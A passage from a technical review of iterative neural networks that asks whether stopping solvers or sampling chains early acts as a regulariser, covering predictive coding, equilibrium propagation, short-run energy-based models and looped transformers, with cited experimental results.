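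In an appendix, Innocenti and colleagues ask whether convergence is necessary and sufficient for good performance. They trained linear residual networks on MNIST with standard scaling and calculated the settled activities exactly. The deepest networks, with 32 hidden layers, became trainable in that their training and test losses fell steadily, but their test accuracy stayed at chance.

The test loss also fell, so this isn't overfitting. It started much higher in deeper networks, and Innocenti and colleagues suggest that even exact settling can't fully correct for an unstable forward pass. They conclude that convergence is necessary but not sufficient for standard predictive coding. The one-step result comes from μPC and the exact-settling result from standard scaling, so together they aren't evidence that an intermediate number of steps is best.

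Innocenti and colleagues proved that, with μPC scaling, the settled energy of a linear residual network approaches the ordinary squared error when the network is much wider than it is deep. Full settling then gives the same gradients as backpropagation. At the start of training, this match required a width about 32 times the depth. Their deepest networks were only four times as wide as deep, and in large networks the match broke down during training.

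They also tried an explicit penalty that pulls the activities towards zero. It made the settling problem much easier to solve but left the networks untrainable at every strength they tested, so making settling easier doesn't necessarily improve the network. This failure doesn't rule out a benefit from stopping early, because early stopping from a forward pass pulls the activities towards their forward values rather than towards zero.

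How much full settling helps also depends on the network's initial weights. Oliviers and colleagues compared PyTorch's default initial weights, which make activities shrink rapidly with depth, with weights that preserve the activities' size. With the size-preserving weights, settled predictive coding had nearly perfect alignment at every width they tried, and this fell only slightly with depth. With the default weights, its alignment got much worse in deeper networks and varied widely between runs.

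### Updating the weights without waiting

Incremental predictive coding, proposed by Salvatori and colleagues in 2022, updates the weights after every settling step rather than only when settling ends, then continues settling on the same examples. Innocenti and colleagues cite this method as the main argument for taking only one step before learning. Salvatori and colleagues reported higher test accuracy than standard predictive coding on several image-classification benchmarks.

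With ten settling steps per batch, the standard method updates the weights once and the incremental method ten times, so such a gain would not show that unfinished activities generalise better. Shen and Li's looped language models had a similar confound. A fair test would match both weight updates and settling steps. Goemaere and colleagues also point to an earlier benchmark of many predictive coding variants, none of which scaled well to deep networks.

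### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation settles twice for each example. In the free phase, the network sees only the input, and its settled output is its prediction. In the nudged phase, an extra energy term of strength β pulls the output slightly towards the target. Each weight then changes in proportion to

(product of the two activities it connects when nudged − the same product when free)/β.

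If both phases settle completely and β is very small, this gives the exact gradient of the loss at the free equilibrium.

The activities may never settle. Innocenti and colleagues show that the energy of a linear network can have no minimum, even with one unit per layer, if a weight is larger than 1. Practical networks avoid this by limiting the range of the activities.

The scalar layer z ← 0.9·z + θ is a one-unit example because each step follows the gradient of the energy 0.05·z² − θz downhill. Suppose again that the target is 10. The nudge adds ½β(z − 10)² to the energy, and the update to θ is (nudged z − free z)/β. With θ = 0.5, the free state settles at 5 and the exact update is 50. A nudge of β = 0.01 gives an update of 45.5, and a nudge of β = −0.01, which pushes the output away from the target, gives 55.6. These average 50.5, so choosing the sign at random removes most of the bias.

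A short free phase causes a much larger error. Suppose θ = 1, the correct weight for a converged layer, and the free phase stops after 20 steps at z = 8.78, when the state is still moving by 0.12 per step. If the nudged phase lasts one step, the state moves by that 0.12 plus 0.012 from the nudge. Dividing by β gives an update of 13.4, of which 12.2 is leftover movement unrelated to the target. This movement grows with θ, so training would increase θ without limit.

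In their original experiments, Scellier and Bengio reduced this problem with a warm start. They stored the free state of every training image and started from it the next time that image came up. In the example, 20 more steps from the stored state would cut the leftover movement from 0.12 to 0.015. Deeper networks still needed longer free phases, from 20 steps with one hidden layer to 500 with three. Test images have no stored state, so a free phase that is long enough in training may be too short at test time.

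They also chose the sign of β at random for each nudged phase and said that this helped to regularise the network. The scalar layer suggests another explanation. With θ = 1 and a 20-step free phase, the update is 13.4 for a positive nudge and −10.9 for a negative one. Averaging the two cancels the leftover movement and leaves 1.2, which is exactly the distance between the stopped state and the target. Training with random signs would therefore lead, on average, to θ = 1.14, where the layer outputs 10 after 20 steps.

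The random sign also makes individual updates much noisier, and that noise might regularise. Running the nudged phase with both signs for every example and averaging the results would separate the two effects, because it would keep the lower bias and remove the noise from the sign. If test accuracy stayed the same or improved while training accuracy did not fall, the benefit would come from a more accurate gradient.

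## What happens when energy-based models are trained with short chains?

Researchers can train an energy-based model with sampling chains that start from noise and stop after N steps. If N is too small for the chains to converge, the model tends to generate good samples after about N steps and worse ones after many more, because its weights adapt to the length of the chain. Sample quality stops depending on N in this way when the chains are long enough to converge. A model trained with short chains can generate good samples in a fixed number of steps even if its energy function describes the data badly. There is no good evidence that shorter chains improve performance on held-out data.

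### Why the gradient needs samples

An energy-based model turns energies into probabilities by

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible state. Training tries to maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to the weights θ is

⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_model − ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_data.

The brackets denote averages over states drawn from the model and from the training data. Following this gradient lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of states the model generates.

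The model average comes from Z, which changes whenever the weights do. Nobody can compute this average directly for images, since even a black-and-white image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible states. It is usually estimated with a Markov chain, a sequence of small random changes that eventually visits each state in proportion to its probability under p. In Langevin sampling, each step moves the state downhill in energy and adds noise. The mixing time is the number of steps until the state barely depends on where the chain started, and it can be very long.

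Contrastive divergence, which Hinton proposed in 2002, starts the chain at training examples and stops it after N steps, often just one. The average over these unfinished samples then replaces the model average:

change in θ ∝ ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_N − ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩_data.

Persistent contrastive divergence continues each chain from where it stopped at the previous update. Another option is to start every chain from random noise.

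The starting point matters as much as the number of steps. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the energy is ½(x − μ)², with μ as the only weight. Each step of the chain moves the state a tenth of the way towards μ and adds enough noise to keep the standard deviation at 1. The exact gradient is the data mean minus the model mean, so training with it leads to μ = 10.

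If the chain starts from noise with mean 0, its mean after five steps is 0.41·μ, so training gives μ = 24.4, as in the scalar layer. The table compares the resulting models when they generate samples from noise.

| Chain used in training | Learned μ | Sample mean, M = 5 | Sample mean, M = 50 | Log-likelihood lost per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps from noise | 24.4 | 10 | 24.3 | 104 nats |
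| 5 steps from data | 10 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 0 |

The model trained with chains that start from noise samples perfectly when run for five steps, but the density it learns is very inaccurate. It loses as much likelihood on new examples as on training examples, so the inaccuracy is not due to overfitting. Starting the chains from the data makes the gradient 59% too small, but the gradient is still zero at the correct parameter value.

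### The bias of contrastive divergence

Contrastive divergence finds the right weights in this example because the model can match the data exactly. When it does, a chain started from the data is already in the model's own distribution and stays there, so the update is zero. Real data are nearly always too complicated for the model to match exactly, so a few steps from the data can give different averages from a converged chain.

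The resulting bias appears in a model with two on–off units and one weight, which changes only the energy of the state in which both units are on. Suppose both units are on in half the data and only the first is on in the other half. Maximum likelihood gives the "both on" state a probability of 50%, while one-step contrastive divergence, resampling the first unit and then the second, gives it 54%.

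Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005) proved in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning* that such a bias exists for almost every data distribution, but they found that it was usually small. When they trained the two-unit model on 10,000 random distributions, the difference between the two solutions was almost always less than 5% of the error that remained after maximum likelihood training. The bias was largest when many states had almost no probability, which is typical of real data.

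In a larger model with hidden units, each contrastive divergence solution was close to a maximum likelihood solution but never fitted the data better than it did. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton therefore suggested training mostly with contrastive divergence and switching to exact gradients at the end. On small patches of handwritten digits, this reached about the same error as using exact gradients throughout, with roughly a tenth of the estimated computation.

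These experiments measured fit to the training distribution, so they don't show whether short chains have a regularising effect. They also left out sampling noise. Including it would have favoured contrastive divergence, because its gradient estimates vary less. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) later showed in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence* that the one-step update for a common type of model is not the gradient of any function. They also constructed a penalty term that makes training cycle forever.

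### Keeping the sampler and discarding the energy

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained image models with chains that always started from noise and stopped after the same number of steps. They called the result a wrong sampler of a wrong model, but it generated realistic faces and bedrooms. After training, they kept the fixed-length sampler as the model and no longer treated the energy function as a description of the data.

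Their justification is that training stops when the average of ∂E/∂θ over the unfinished samples equals its average over the data. The N-step sampler can meet this condition even when the distribution the energy defines does not. In the example above, the matched average is the mean.

Shorter chains gave worse images. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), was 63.8 with 100-step chains and 182.5 with 10-step chains. Part of this gap came from noise that the researchers added to the training images to stabilise short chains. With the same added noise as the 10-step model, the 100-step model scored 132.5, which was still better.

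Running the chain for longer after training can ruin the images. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found in a companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, that long chains in earlier convolutional models all drifted to oversaturated, unrealistic pictures. They obtained realistic long-run samples by tuning the noise and using persistent chains of 500 steps. Training could be stable without the chains converging, but the energy was then not a valid density.

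### Boltzmann machines that remember N

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) measured this dependence on N directly in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, which are energy-based models with one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer. They trained these models on MNIST with chains of 10 to 10,000 steps from random starts, then sampled from them for up to 100,000 steps.

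Mixing slowed as the model learned, so a chain that was long enough early in training became too short later. The mixing time passed N after about 1,000 weight updates with N = 10 and about 100,000 with N = 10,000. From then on, sample quality peaked when the number of sampling steps was close to N. Results were similar on eight other datasets.

The next table compares three models, all trained with 10-step chains.

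| Start of training chains | Likelihood of the dataset | Digits generated from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Very poor | Good after 10 steps, too many 1s after long runs |
| Data | High | None |
| Previous samples | About as high as with 10,000 steps | Only after very long runs |

The first row matches the bell-curve example, with good samples at N steps and a bad density. The second row is worse than the example predicts. The usual explanation, which Decelle and colleagues repeat, is that chains starting from the data shape the energy only near the data, which leaves the data in separate wells that a chain from a random start cannot reach. The bell-curve example doesn't show this problem because its model has only one well.

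Decelle and colleagues recommend short chains for generating samples with little compute and long ones for learning the distribution. On MNIST, persistent chains needed about 1,000 steps per update to match the sample quality of 10-step chains from random starts. Short chains probably had this advantage because the short-chain model used the same procedure in training and generation, while the persistent model had to generate from a random start that it no longer used in training.

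Short chains remain normal practice for these models (*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models*, 2026). Persistent chains can also fail if they move too slowly. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) derived equations for a simplified model in which the chain and the weights change together. The chain is guaranteed to keep up with the weights only in the limit of infinitely fast sampling. When it lags, the model can eventually get worse as training continues, so truncating the chain creates a reason to stop training the weights early.

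### Short chains in transformers

Recent image models still depend on the number of Langevin steps used in each training update, though less sharply. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a transformer with 40 steps per update, starting from noise or stored samples. Its best FID on ImageNet was 3.82, using 60 steps to generate each image. With more steps, the images became easier to recognise but less varied, and FID worsened. Training from stored samples continues earlier chains, which may explain why the best number of generation steps was above 40.

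Lee and colleagues treat the unfinished chain as a source of error. They add a loss term that pushes the sampler toward varied, low-energy images, which brings its output closer to the distribution the energy function defines.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) train energy-based models differently in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. An Energy-Based Transformer starts with a random guess, for example at the next word, and improves it by gradient descent on a learned energy. The loss compares the final guess with the correct answer, and backpropagation goes through the descent steps. Training therefore needs neither the normalising constant Z nor samples from the model. The models took only two or three steps in training because longer descents were unstable, not to improve generalisation.

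To make extra steps useful at test time, Gladstone and colleagues randomised the step size and the number of steps, added noise, and stored earlier guesses in a replay buffer so the model could resume from them later. They then removed these techniques one at a time. The table shows how much each model's perplexity improved with extra computation on a bracket-matching task unlike the training text. In the last column, each model also generated several guesses and kept the one with the lowest energy.

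| Training | More steps | More steps and several guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All four techniques | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Randomising the step size helped most, and randomising the number of steps also helped. Noise and the replay buffer reduced the gain from extra steps alone, and they helped only slightly when the model could choose among guesses.

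These percentages compare each model with itself at its minimum number of steps. A model that starts with worse predictions can improve more and still finish behind, so the table does not show which training recipe gives the lowest perplexity. In a separate comparison, models with all four techniques had a higher loss than models with none, although their loss fell slightly faster with scale. The two groups also differed in other settings. The evidence therefore supports the claim that randomisation makes extra steps usable, but not that it generally improves held-out performance.

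The same paper offers some evidence that the architecture as a whole generalises better. An Energy-Based Transformer had a worse perplexity than an ordinary transformer on its pretraining text, 33.4 against 31.4, but a better one on three of four other datasets. On school maths problems, its perplexity was 43.3 against 49.6. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a shorter descent, so the difference may have nothing to do with truncation. The language models were also trained on each text only once, which leaves little overfitting for a regulariser to prevent.

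### Sample quality, likelihood and memorisation

Good samples are weak evidence of generalisation, because a program that returned random training images would score very well on FID. Held-out likelihood would expose such copying, because it is low when a model gives little probability to images it has not seen. But a short-chain model's likelihood is computed from its energy, which defines a distribution that its sampler never reaches. Decelle and colleagues also do not separate training from held-out examples when they report likelihood.

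The best direct evidence against pure memorisation comes from the short-run sampler of Nijkamp and colleagues. They searched for starting noise that would make the sampler reproduce 1,000 held-out images, and its error was lower than that of two standard generative models. The search works because a chain that has not converged still depends on its starting point, which a converged chain does not. Stopping early therefore helps with reconstruction, but they did not compare held-out error between short and long chains.

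A short chain also doesn't necessarily limit how closely a model fits its training set. If a small sample in the bell-curve example happens to have a mean of 10.3, the five-step sampler and a converged one both learn to reproduce 10.3 exactly, so both copy the sampling error. The five-step sampler can do this because training adjusts μ to make up for the missing steps. In a large network, a short chain could restrict the possible distributions more severely, as a shallow network does, but on CIFAR-10 the visible result was poorer images.

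In a related model, stopping training early has a clearer regularising effect than using short sampling chains. *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023) studies a Hopfield-like network, which stores patterns as energy minima, and links each strength of an explicit penalty to a stopping time for training without one. Stopping training early limits how closely the weights can fit the data, which a short sampling chain does not necessarily do.

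## When do extra iterations at test time help, and when do they hurt?

Extra iterations help most on problems harder than those in training, and mainly in networks whose answers depend little on the starting state or the number of iterations. Other networks give worse answers when they run for more iterations than in training, sometimes after finding the right one. Ramzi and colleagues found almost no gain from extra iterations on test data that resemble the training data, so most of the evidence for a gain comes from puzzles and other tasks whose difficulty researchers can vary.

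### Why independence from the starting state matters

Suppose a network trained with N steps runs for a larger number of steps, M, at test time. Its last N steps repeat the computation it performed in training, except that they begin from the state it reached after M − N steps. If the network gives the right answer after N steps from every starting state, it also gives the right answer for every M > N. Training from a single starting state doesn't ensure that the network gives the right answer from other states.

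In the scalar layer z ← a·z + θ, a fraction aᴺ of the starting state remains after N steps. The overshoot at convergence described earlier, aᴺ/(1 − aᴺ), depends on the same fraction. With N = 5, a slope of a = 0.9 keeps 59% of the starting state and overshoots by 144%, while a slope of 0.5 keeps 3% and overshoots by 3%. Training from varied starting states penalises this remaining fraction, which also reduces the overshoot if the slope is trainable.

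Anil, Pokle and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. To measure this, they ran the network on each input twice, once from the usual start and once from the solution to a different input, and compared the directions of the two final states. A score of 1 means the directions are identical.

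They trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes and on prefix sums, where the network takes a string of 32 bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. They then tested the networks on larger mazes and longer strings. Networks with high scores generally kept improving with more steps, while those with low scores got worse when run for more steps than in training, even on problems of the training size. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate from the usual starting state, but its accuracy fell to zero when an optimiser chose starting states to cause errors. A network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100% under the same attack.

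This correlation could have had another cause, so Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states for half of the examples, or with a random number of steps. Both changes raised the path independence scores and the accuracy on ordinary and harder problems. A penalty that pushed apart the solutions reached from different starting states lowered the scores and the accuracy.

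Some networks trained with random starting states took only five steps in training and were far from converging. At test time they did poorly with five steps, even on problems like those in training, but performed perfectly with many more. This fits Ramzi and colleagues' theory, in which extra steps can remove only the error that training leaves behind. That error was large here because five steps were too few to erase the effect of the random starts.

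Path independence doesn't require convergence in training. A deep equilibrium model trained with phantom gradients had a residual of 11.8 on 9 × 9 mazes, but its accuracy on 25 × 25 mazes was 99.9%. The residual was 1.4 for a model trained with exact gradients. Path independence doesn't require a fixed point at test time either. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states, and the cycle differed between two solvers, but its accuracy was above 99.9% with both.

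### Attractors in a Sudoku solver

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) argues that extra steps help when a trained network's attractors correspond to correct answers. An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that nearby states move towards as the network iterates. If every attractor gives a wrong answer, more computation cannot help. If right and wrong attractors coexist, a run that has settled into a wrong one tends to stay there, so restarting from another random state helps more than continuing. If the right attractor draws in a wide range of states and there are no wrong ones, extra steps reliably improve the answer.

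A modified version of the Tiny Recursive Model starts each run from a random state and adds a little noise at every step. Training used at most 16 iterations, each with 42 layer evaluations on Sudoku.

| Computation at test time | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 iterations | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 iterations, 128 restarts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

An ordinary feedforward network scored at most 2.6% on the same Sudoku puzzles. Most of the rise from 2.6% to 99.8% came from how the iterative network was designed and trained, while running it longer added 6.6 points and restarting it added another 6.8. Reusing two blocks 21 times, instead of stacking 42 different ones, raised test accuracy from 2.6% to 32.6% with almost the same training accuracy. That gain in generalisation came from sharing weights, not from stopping early.

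The extra iterations helped here even though the test puzzles come from the same collection as the training puzzles. Before Huang and colleagues added noise and random starts, the network solved only 82% of its training puzzles, so training had left errors that further steps could remove. The equilibrium models with flat curves may have had less to gain.

Accuracy rose as the residual fell, and Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which a small residual guarantees a correct answer:

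residual < (1 − L)·γ/G.

Here L is the factor by which each step shrinks distances near the attractor, γ is the margin by which the correct answer leads at the attractor, and G is an upper bound on how fast that margin changes as the state moves. With L = 0.9, the residual has to be ten times smaller than the distance from the attractor within which the answer is guaranteed to be right. The condition also assumes that the attractor gives the right answer, which we can't tell from the residual.

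With several restarts, Huang and colleagues chose the run with the smallest recent residual. This worked better than a majority vote in the modified network, but it could do worse in the original Tiny Recursive Model, where some runs settled on wrong answers. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) gives another case where a lower residual did not ensure better output. Reusing all the states from the previous generation step cut the final residual from 0.018 to 0.005 but could carry outdated information forward.

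### Overthinking and access to the input

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) use "overthinking" to mean the drop in accuracy when a recurrent network runs for too many iterations beyond the number used in training. They traced much of this drop to the network receiving the problem only once, at the start of the loop.

The scalar layer shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the starting state is the input x and the update is z ← 0.9·z. After five steps the state is 0.59·x, and an output layer can learn to recover x by multiplying by 1.69. After 50 steps the state is 0.005·x, so the same output layer returns less than 1% of x. If each step also adds the input, as in z ← 0.9·z + x, the state converges to 10·x. A loop that loses the effect of its starting state therefore needs the input at every step, because otherwise its state loses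 the information about the input too.

Bansal and colleagues gave their networks this access and also changed the training. They first ran the network for a random number of steps without recording gradients. They then ran it from the resulting state for another random number of steps and trained it to give the right answer at the end. The network learned to continue from states it had produced itself, as it has to when it runs for longer at test time.

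With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 steps solved over 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps. The original networks, which had neither change, solved none. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% on average, compared with 83% for networks that only had access to the input. Every network without that access failed. The best networks solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes after training on 9 × 9 mazes.

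Bansal and colleagues ran networks on one maze for 50 steps, then replaced each network's state with the state from a different maze. Networks with access to the input corrected the state and solved the original maze, whereas a network without it could only solve the maze stored in its new state.

A preliminary test also used a loss that penalised long running times. Networks trained with this loss reached over 99% accuracy in training and 93.8% on 33 × 33 mazes, but they solved no 59 × 59 mazes. Pressure to finish early therefore hurt performance on unfamiliar problems here, whereas a useful regulariser should have improved it.

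### When more steps spoil the answer

Access to the input does not always prevent overthinking. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, trained image classifiers with 30 inference steps on slightly noisy CIFAR-10 images, then ran them for up to 100 steps on images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur and fog. Each step had access to features of the input image. In one network, Conv-GRU, the state stopped changing after a little over 20 steps, yet the classification loss kept rising and accuracy fell.

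To choose a stopping point without labels, Tran and colleagues trained each network on a second task, recognising whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Since they had applied the rotations themselves, they could measure accuracy on this task at every step and stop where it was highest.

| Network | Average stopping step | Accuracy there | Best accuracy at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
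| With direct access to the picture | 21.0 | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Conv-GRU | 19.6 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Conv-LiGRU, a more stable version | 23.6 | 52.5% | 52.9% |

The rule did 0.4 to 1.7 points worse than the best step, which can't be identified without the labels. It chooses one step for a whole set of pictures, so it needs many test examples with the same kind of corruption. It also works poorly for pictures whose orientation is hard to recognise.

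These stopping points are below the training length of 30 steps, so this is the closest case so far to an unfinished state generalising better than a finished one. The pictures differ from those in training, so the network's later steps may amplify features that the corruption has distorted. But the step count was chosen after training and for one type of shift, which makes this a weaker result than a lower test error from training with fewer steps.

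In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that extra loops at test time could both help and hurt the same models. They trained small looped transformers to follow chains of facts, for example from a song to its performer to the performer's spouse, where each link is one hop. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 hops, one trained with six loops could follow chains of 14 hops and one trained with eight loops could follow chains of 19, but only when they ran more loops at test time than in training.

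For chains of every length, the correct answer's lead over its closest rival grew with more loops, reached a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop could produce a wrong answer on the problems that needed the most loops. Supplying the input at every loop did not prevent the decline, although it did for Bansal and colleagues' mazes. This may be because the chains depend on facts that are stored in the weights and not in the input.

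### Eight looped language models

*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a looped language model as a fixed-point solver stopped before it converges, with the distance to the converged state shrinking geometrically as the number of loops grows. But getting closer to that state doesn't guarantee a better prediction, as Kolokolov's models showed.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from four families by how well each loop predicted the next token of a prompt. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four loops. When it ran for six, its accuracy fell from 0.605 to 0.580 and its confidence became less reliable. Extra loops also hurt the larger Ouro, which did best at four, even though its state settled for more than 93% of tokens.

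Versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning did best after one or two loops on most datasets. In the smaller version, the later loops corrected 7.0% of the first predictions and turned 9.1% from right to wrong. But this test covers prompt tokens, and reasoning training mostly rewards good answers, so the later loops may still help solve problems.

Huginn's accuracy rose from 0.454 after one loop to 0.620, with 95% of the gain by loops 8 to 10, and then stayed flat. But Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for only 16 loops, and its training used 32 on average. The rise therefore shows that Huginn needs several loops to predict well, as its training would suggest, but it is little evidence of what happens when the model runs for longer than in training. Ouro was run for two loops more than in training, so the two results are not directly comparable.

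The models also differ in several ways. Ouro receives the prompt once and was always trained with four loops. Huginn reads the prompt at every loop, starts from a random state and was trained with random loop counts. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting states to see how much each model's loop depends on them. Noise four times as large as the state reduced Ouro's answers to broken or unrelated text, while noise 50 times as large as the state barely affected Huginn. This is strong evidence that Huginn is path independent, but it can't show which of its three features is responsible.

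These looped models changed their leading prediction about as often on hard maths problems as on easy ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest levels. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the generated tokens were already final after the first loop. Language models may therefore gain less from extra loops than puzzle solvers do, because most tokens need little computation.

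### Do random step counts act as a regulariser?

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with random loop counts so that it would still work when it ran for longer at test time. Most counts were below the mean of 32, but a few were much higher. In early experiments they also gave the looped block the step number as an input, and the resulting models could not run for more steps than they had in training. Varying the loop count and leaving out the step number both push the network to learn a step that is useful at any point in the loop.

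For squared error, this pressure has an exact form. If the output after N steps is z_N and the target is y, then averaging over random N gives

average of (z_N − y)² = (average of z_N − y)² + variance of z_N.

The variance term penalises outputs that change with the step count. For example, if the scalar layer's slope is fixed at 0.9, the target is 10, and N is 5 or 20 with equal probability, training gives θ = 1.37 and outputs of 5.6 and 12.0. With that slope, no θ gives 10 at both step counts. If training can also lower the slope, the layer can converge sooner and reach the target at both.

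Random counts are therefore a regulariser in the sense that they favour stable solutions, but it is less clear whether they reduce error on ordinary test data. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares them to stochastic depth, an established regulariser that randomly skips layers, and reports a lower validation loss than with fixed counts. In Kolokolov's models, random counts also gave the best looped loss, 2.909, which lies between those of ordinary networks with 6 layers (2.951) and 12 layers (2.818). However, this was only 0.010 nats better than with fixed counts and took three passes instead of two, so the extra pass could explain the whole improvement. In both cases, a test of regularisation would also need the training loss, which should be higher with random counts if they regularise.

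The evidence that training with random iteration counts helps is better for harder problems. Random counts improved accuracy on longer strings in Anil and colleagues' experiments, and Kohli and colleagues' models lost confidence more slowly with random counts than with fixed ones. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that random counts reduce the variation between training runs on inputs longer than those in training. However, when Kohli and colleagues trained one model with random counts between two and eight and another with always eight, on the same chains of up to 12 hops, both reached 19 hops. Random counts did help the model learn longer chains during training, which then let it extrapolate further.

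### Letting the network choose when to stop

Adaptive halting decides when to stop iterating separately for each example. In the best-known version, adaptive computation time, the network learns to output a halting score after each step and is often penalised for taking more steps. Tran and colleagues found that this penalty could make their networks stop after only two or three steps, lowering accuracy by one to two points. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* avoids learned halting because of such failures and uses random step counts instead.

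Huang and colleagues used a learned halting score without a time penalty. The table gives their results on the Sudoku-Lite test set, with one run per puzzle.

| Maximum iterations | Accuracy, no halting | Accuracy, halting | Average iterations, halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 5.4 |
| 64 | 90.9% | 90.1% | 10.9 |
| 256 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 23.8 |
| 1,024 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 58.7 |

Halting saved up to 94% of the computation but lowered accuracy slightly in every row. If stopping early regularised this network at test time, accuracy should have risen in at least some rows.

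Halting during training, by contrast, lowered training accuracy from 99.3% to 82.2% and raised test accuracy from 76.5% to 84.8%, as a regulariser should. Huang and colleagues suggest that it prevents overfitting on easy puzzles by moving on from them sooner. Halting also changes which puzzles the network trains on, because solved puzzles leave the batch early, and this may explain part of the drop in measured training accuracy.

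At least part of the benefit of early stopping comes from the additional task of predicting a halting score, not from running fewer steps. Huang and colleagues found that training the network on this task reduced overfitting even when they ignored the score and ran every step. Stopping once the answer was right was not enough to produce the benefit. When they used the true solutions to decide when to stop in training, test accuracy fell to 13.6%.

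Some halting rules stop too soon because they only check whether the prediction has stopped changing. Kohli and colleagues found that a prediction could be steady but still uncertain, and they got better results by stopping only when it was both steady and confident. Ouro's learned rule stopped too late, three to four loops after the prediction had become final.

### When the solver never leaves its starting point

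If accuracy stays constant as the number of steps grows, the loop may have converged on a good answer, or it may be doing nothing. With the update z ← z, for example, every state is a fixed point, so the residual is zero from the first step and the output is the starting state.

Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, found almost exactly this in a deep equilibrium model whose update imitates a damped physical system. A small feedforward network supplied the starting state, and the part that produced the answer also received the input directly. One task was to decide whether one graph node could be reached from another within a given number of hops. On this task, the solver moved the state by less than a millionth on average, although 99.9% of its runs used all 300 permitted steps.

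Skipping the solver and feeding the starting state straight to the output did not change accuracy in any of the 18 training runs on graphs. The full model was 61.8% accurate, and a model without an equilibrium layer was 61.5% accurate. The number of solver steps was unrelated to the length of the path.

Random starting states did not help, although they had worked for Anil and colleagues. The solver stayed at whichever random state it received, and the output part learned to ignore it. Singh suggests that the network could fit its training data through the direct connection to the input, so training did not push the solver to move. In the prefix-sum and maze networks, by contrast, the answer had to pass through the loop.

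Singh recommends replacing the solver's output with its starting state as a standard test. Setting the output to zero is less reliable, because this also removes any useful information in the starting state. On a second task, logical deduction, zeroing the output lowered the score by up to 44 points in runs where the solver had contributed nothing. The study covers one unusual architecture and two small tasks, so it isn't evidence that most equilibrium models fail in this way.

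### What decides the direction of the effect

The next table compares models by two design choices. Random counts include Bansal and colleagues' method of continuing from a random point in the loop.

| Model and task | Input at every step | Random counts | Effect of steps beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, small mazes | No | No | Accuracy collapses |
| Same | Yes | No | Stays high |
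| Same, chess puzzles | Yes | No | Declines |
| Same | Yes | Yes | Stays high |
| Tran and colleagues, Conv-GRU, corrupted images | Yes | No | Declines |
| Kohli and colleagues, chains of facts | No | No | Reaches longer chains, then loses confidence |
| Same | No | Yes | Same, but loses confidence more slowly |
| Olszowiec and colleagues, Ouro, prompt text | No | No | Declines |

Repeating the input during iteration prevents the worst failures but isn't always enough. Bansal and colleagues' chess networks also needed training with random iteration counts, and Kohli and colleagues' models got worse after too many iterations with or without repeated input. Training with random counts widens the range of iterations a network can use and slows the decline outside that range.

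A falling residual is good evidence only if the states it leads to are correct on data with known answers, because stability doesn't guarantee correct answers. Singh's solver is perfectly stable because it does nothing, and the Conv-GRU and the larger Ouro settle into states that give worse predictions.

How much extra iterations can help depends on how hard the test problem is. A 512-bit string needs more sequential work than a 32-bit one, so a network that has learned a repeatable step can use the extra iterations. On familiar problems, extra iterations can help if the network still makes many errors after training, as the Sudoku solver did. Otherwise, the network has usually done what it can by step N, and further steps can only preserve the answer or make it worse.

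## How can an experiment separate regularisation from other effects of stopping early?

When a network trained with fewer solver steps does better on new data, regularisation is one of at least seven possible causes. The table lists six others, the pattern each would produce, and a control that would test for it.

| Other cause | Pattern it would produce | Control |
|---|---|---|
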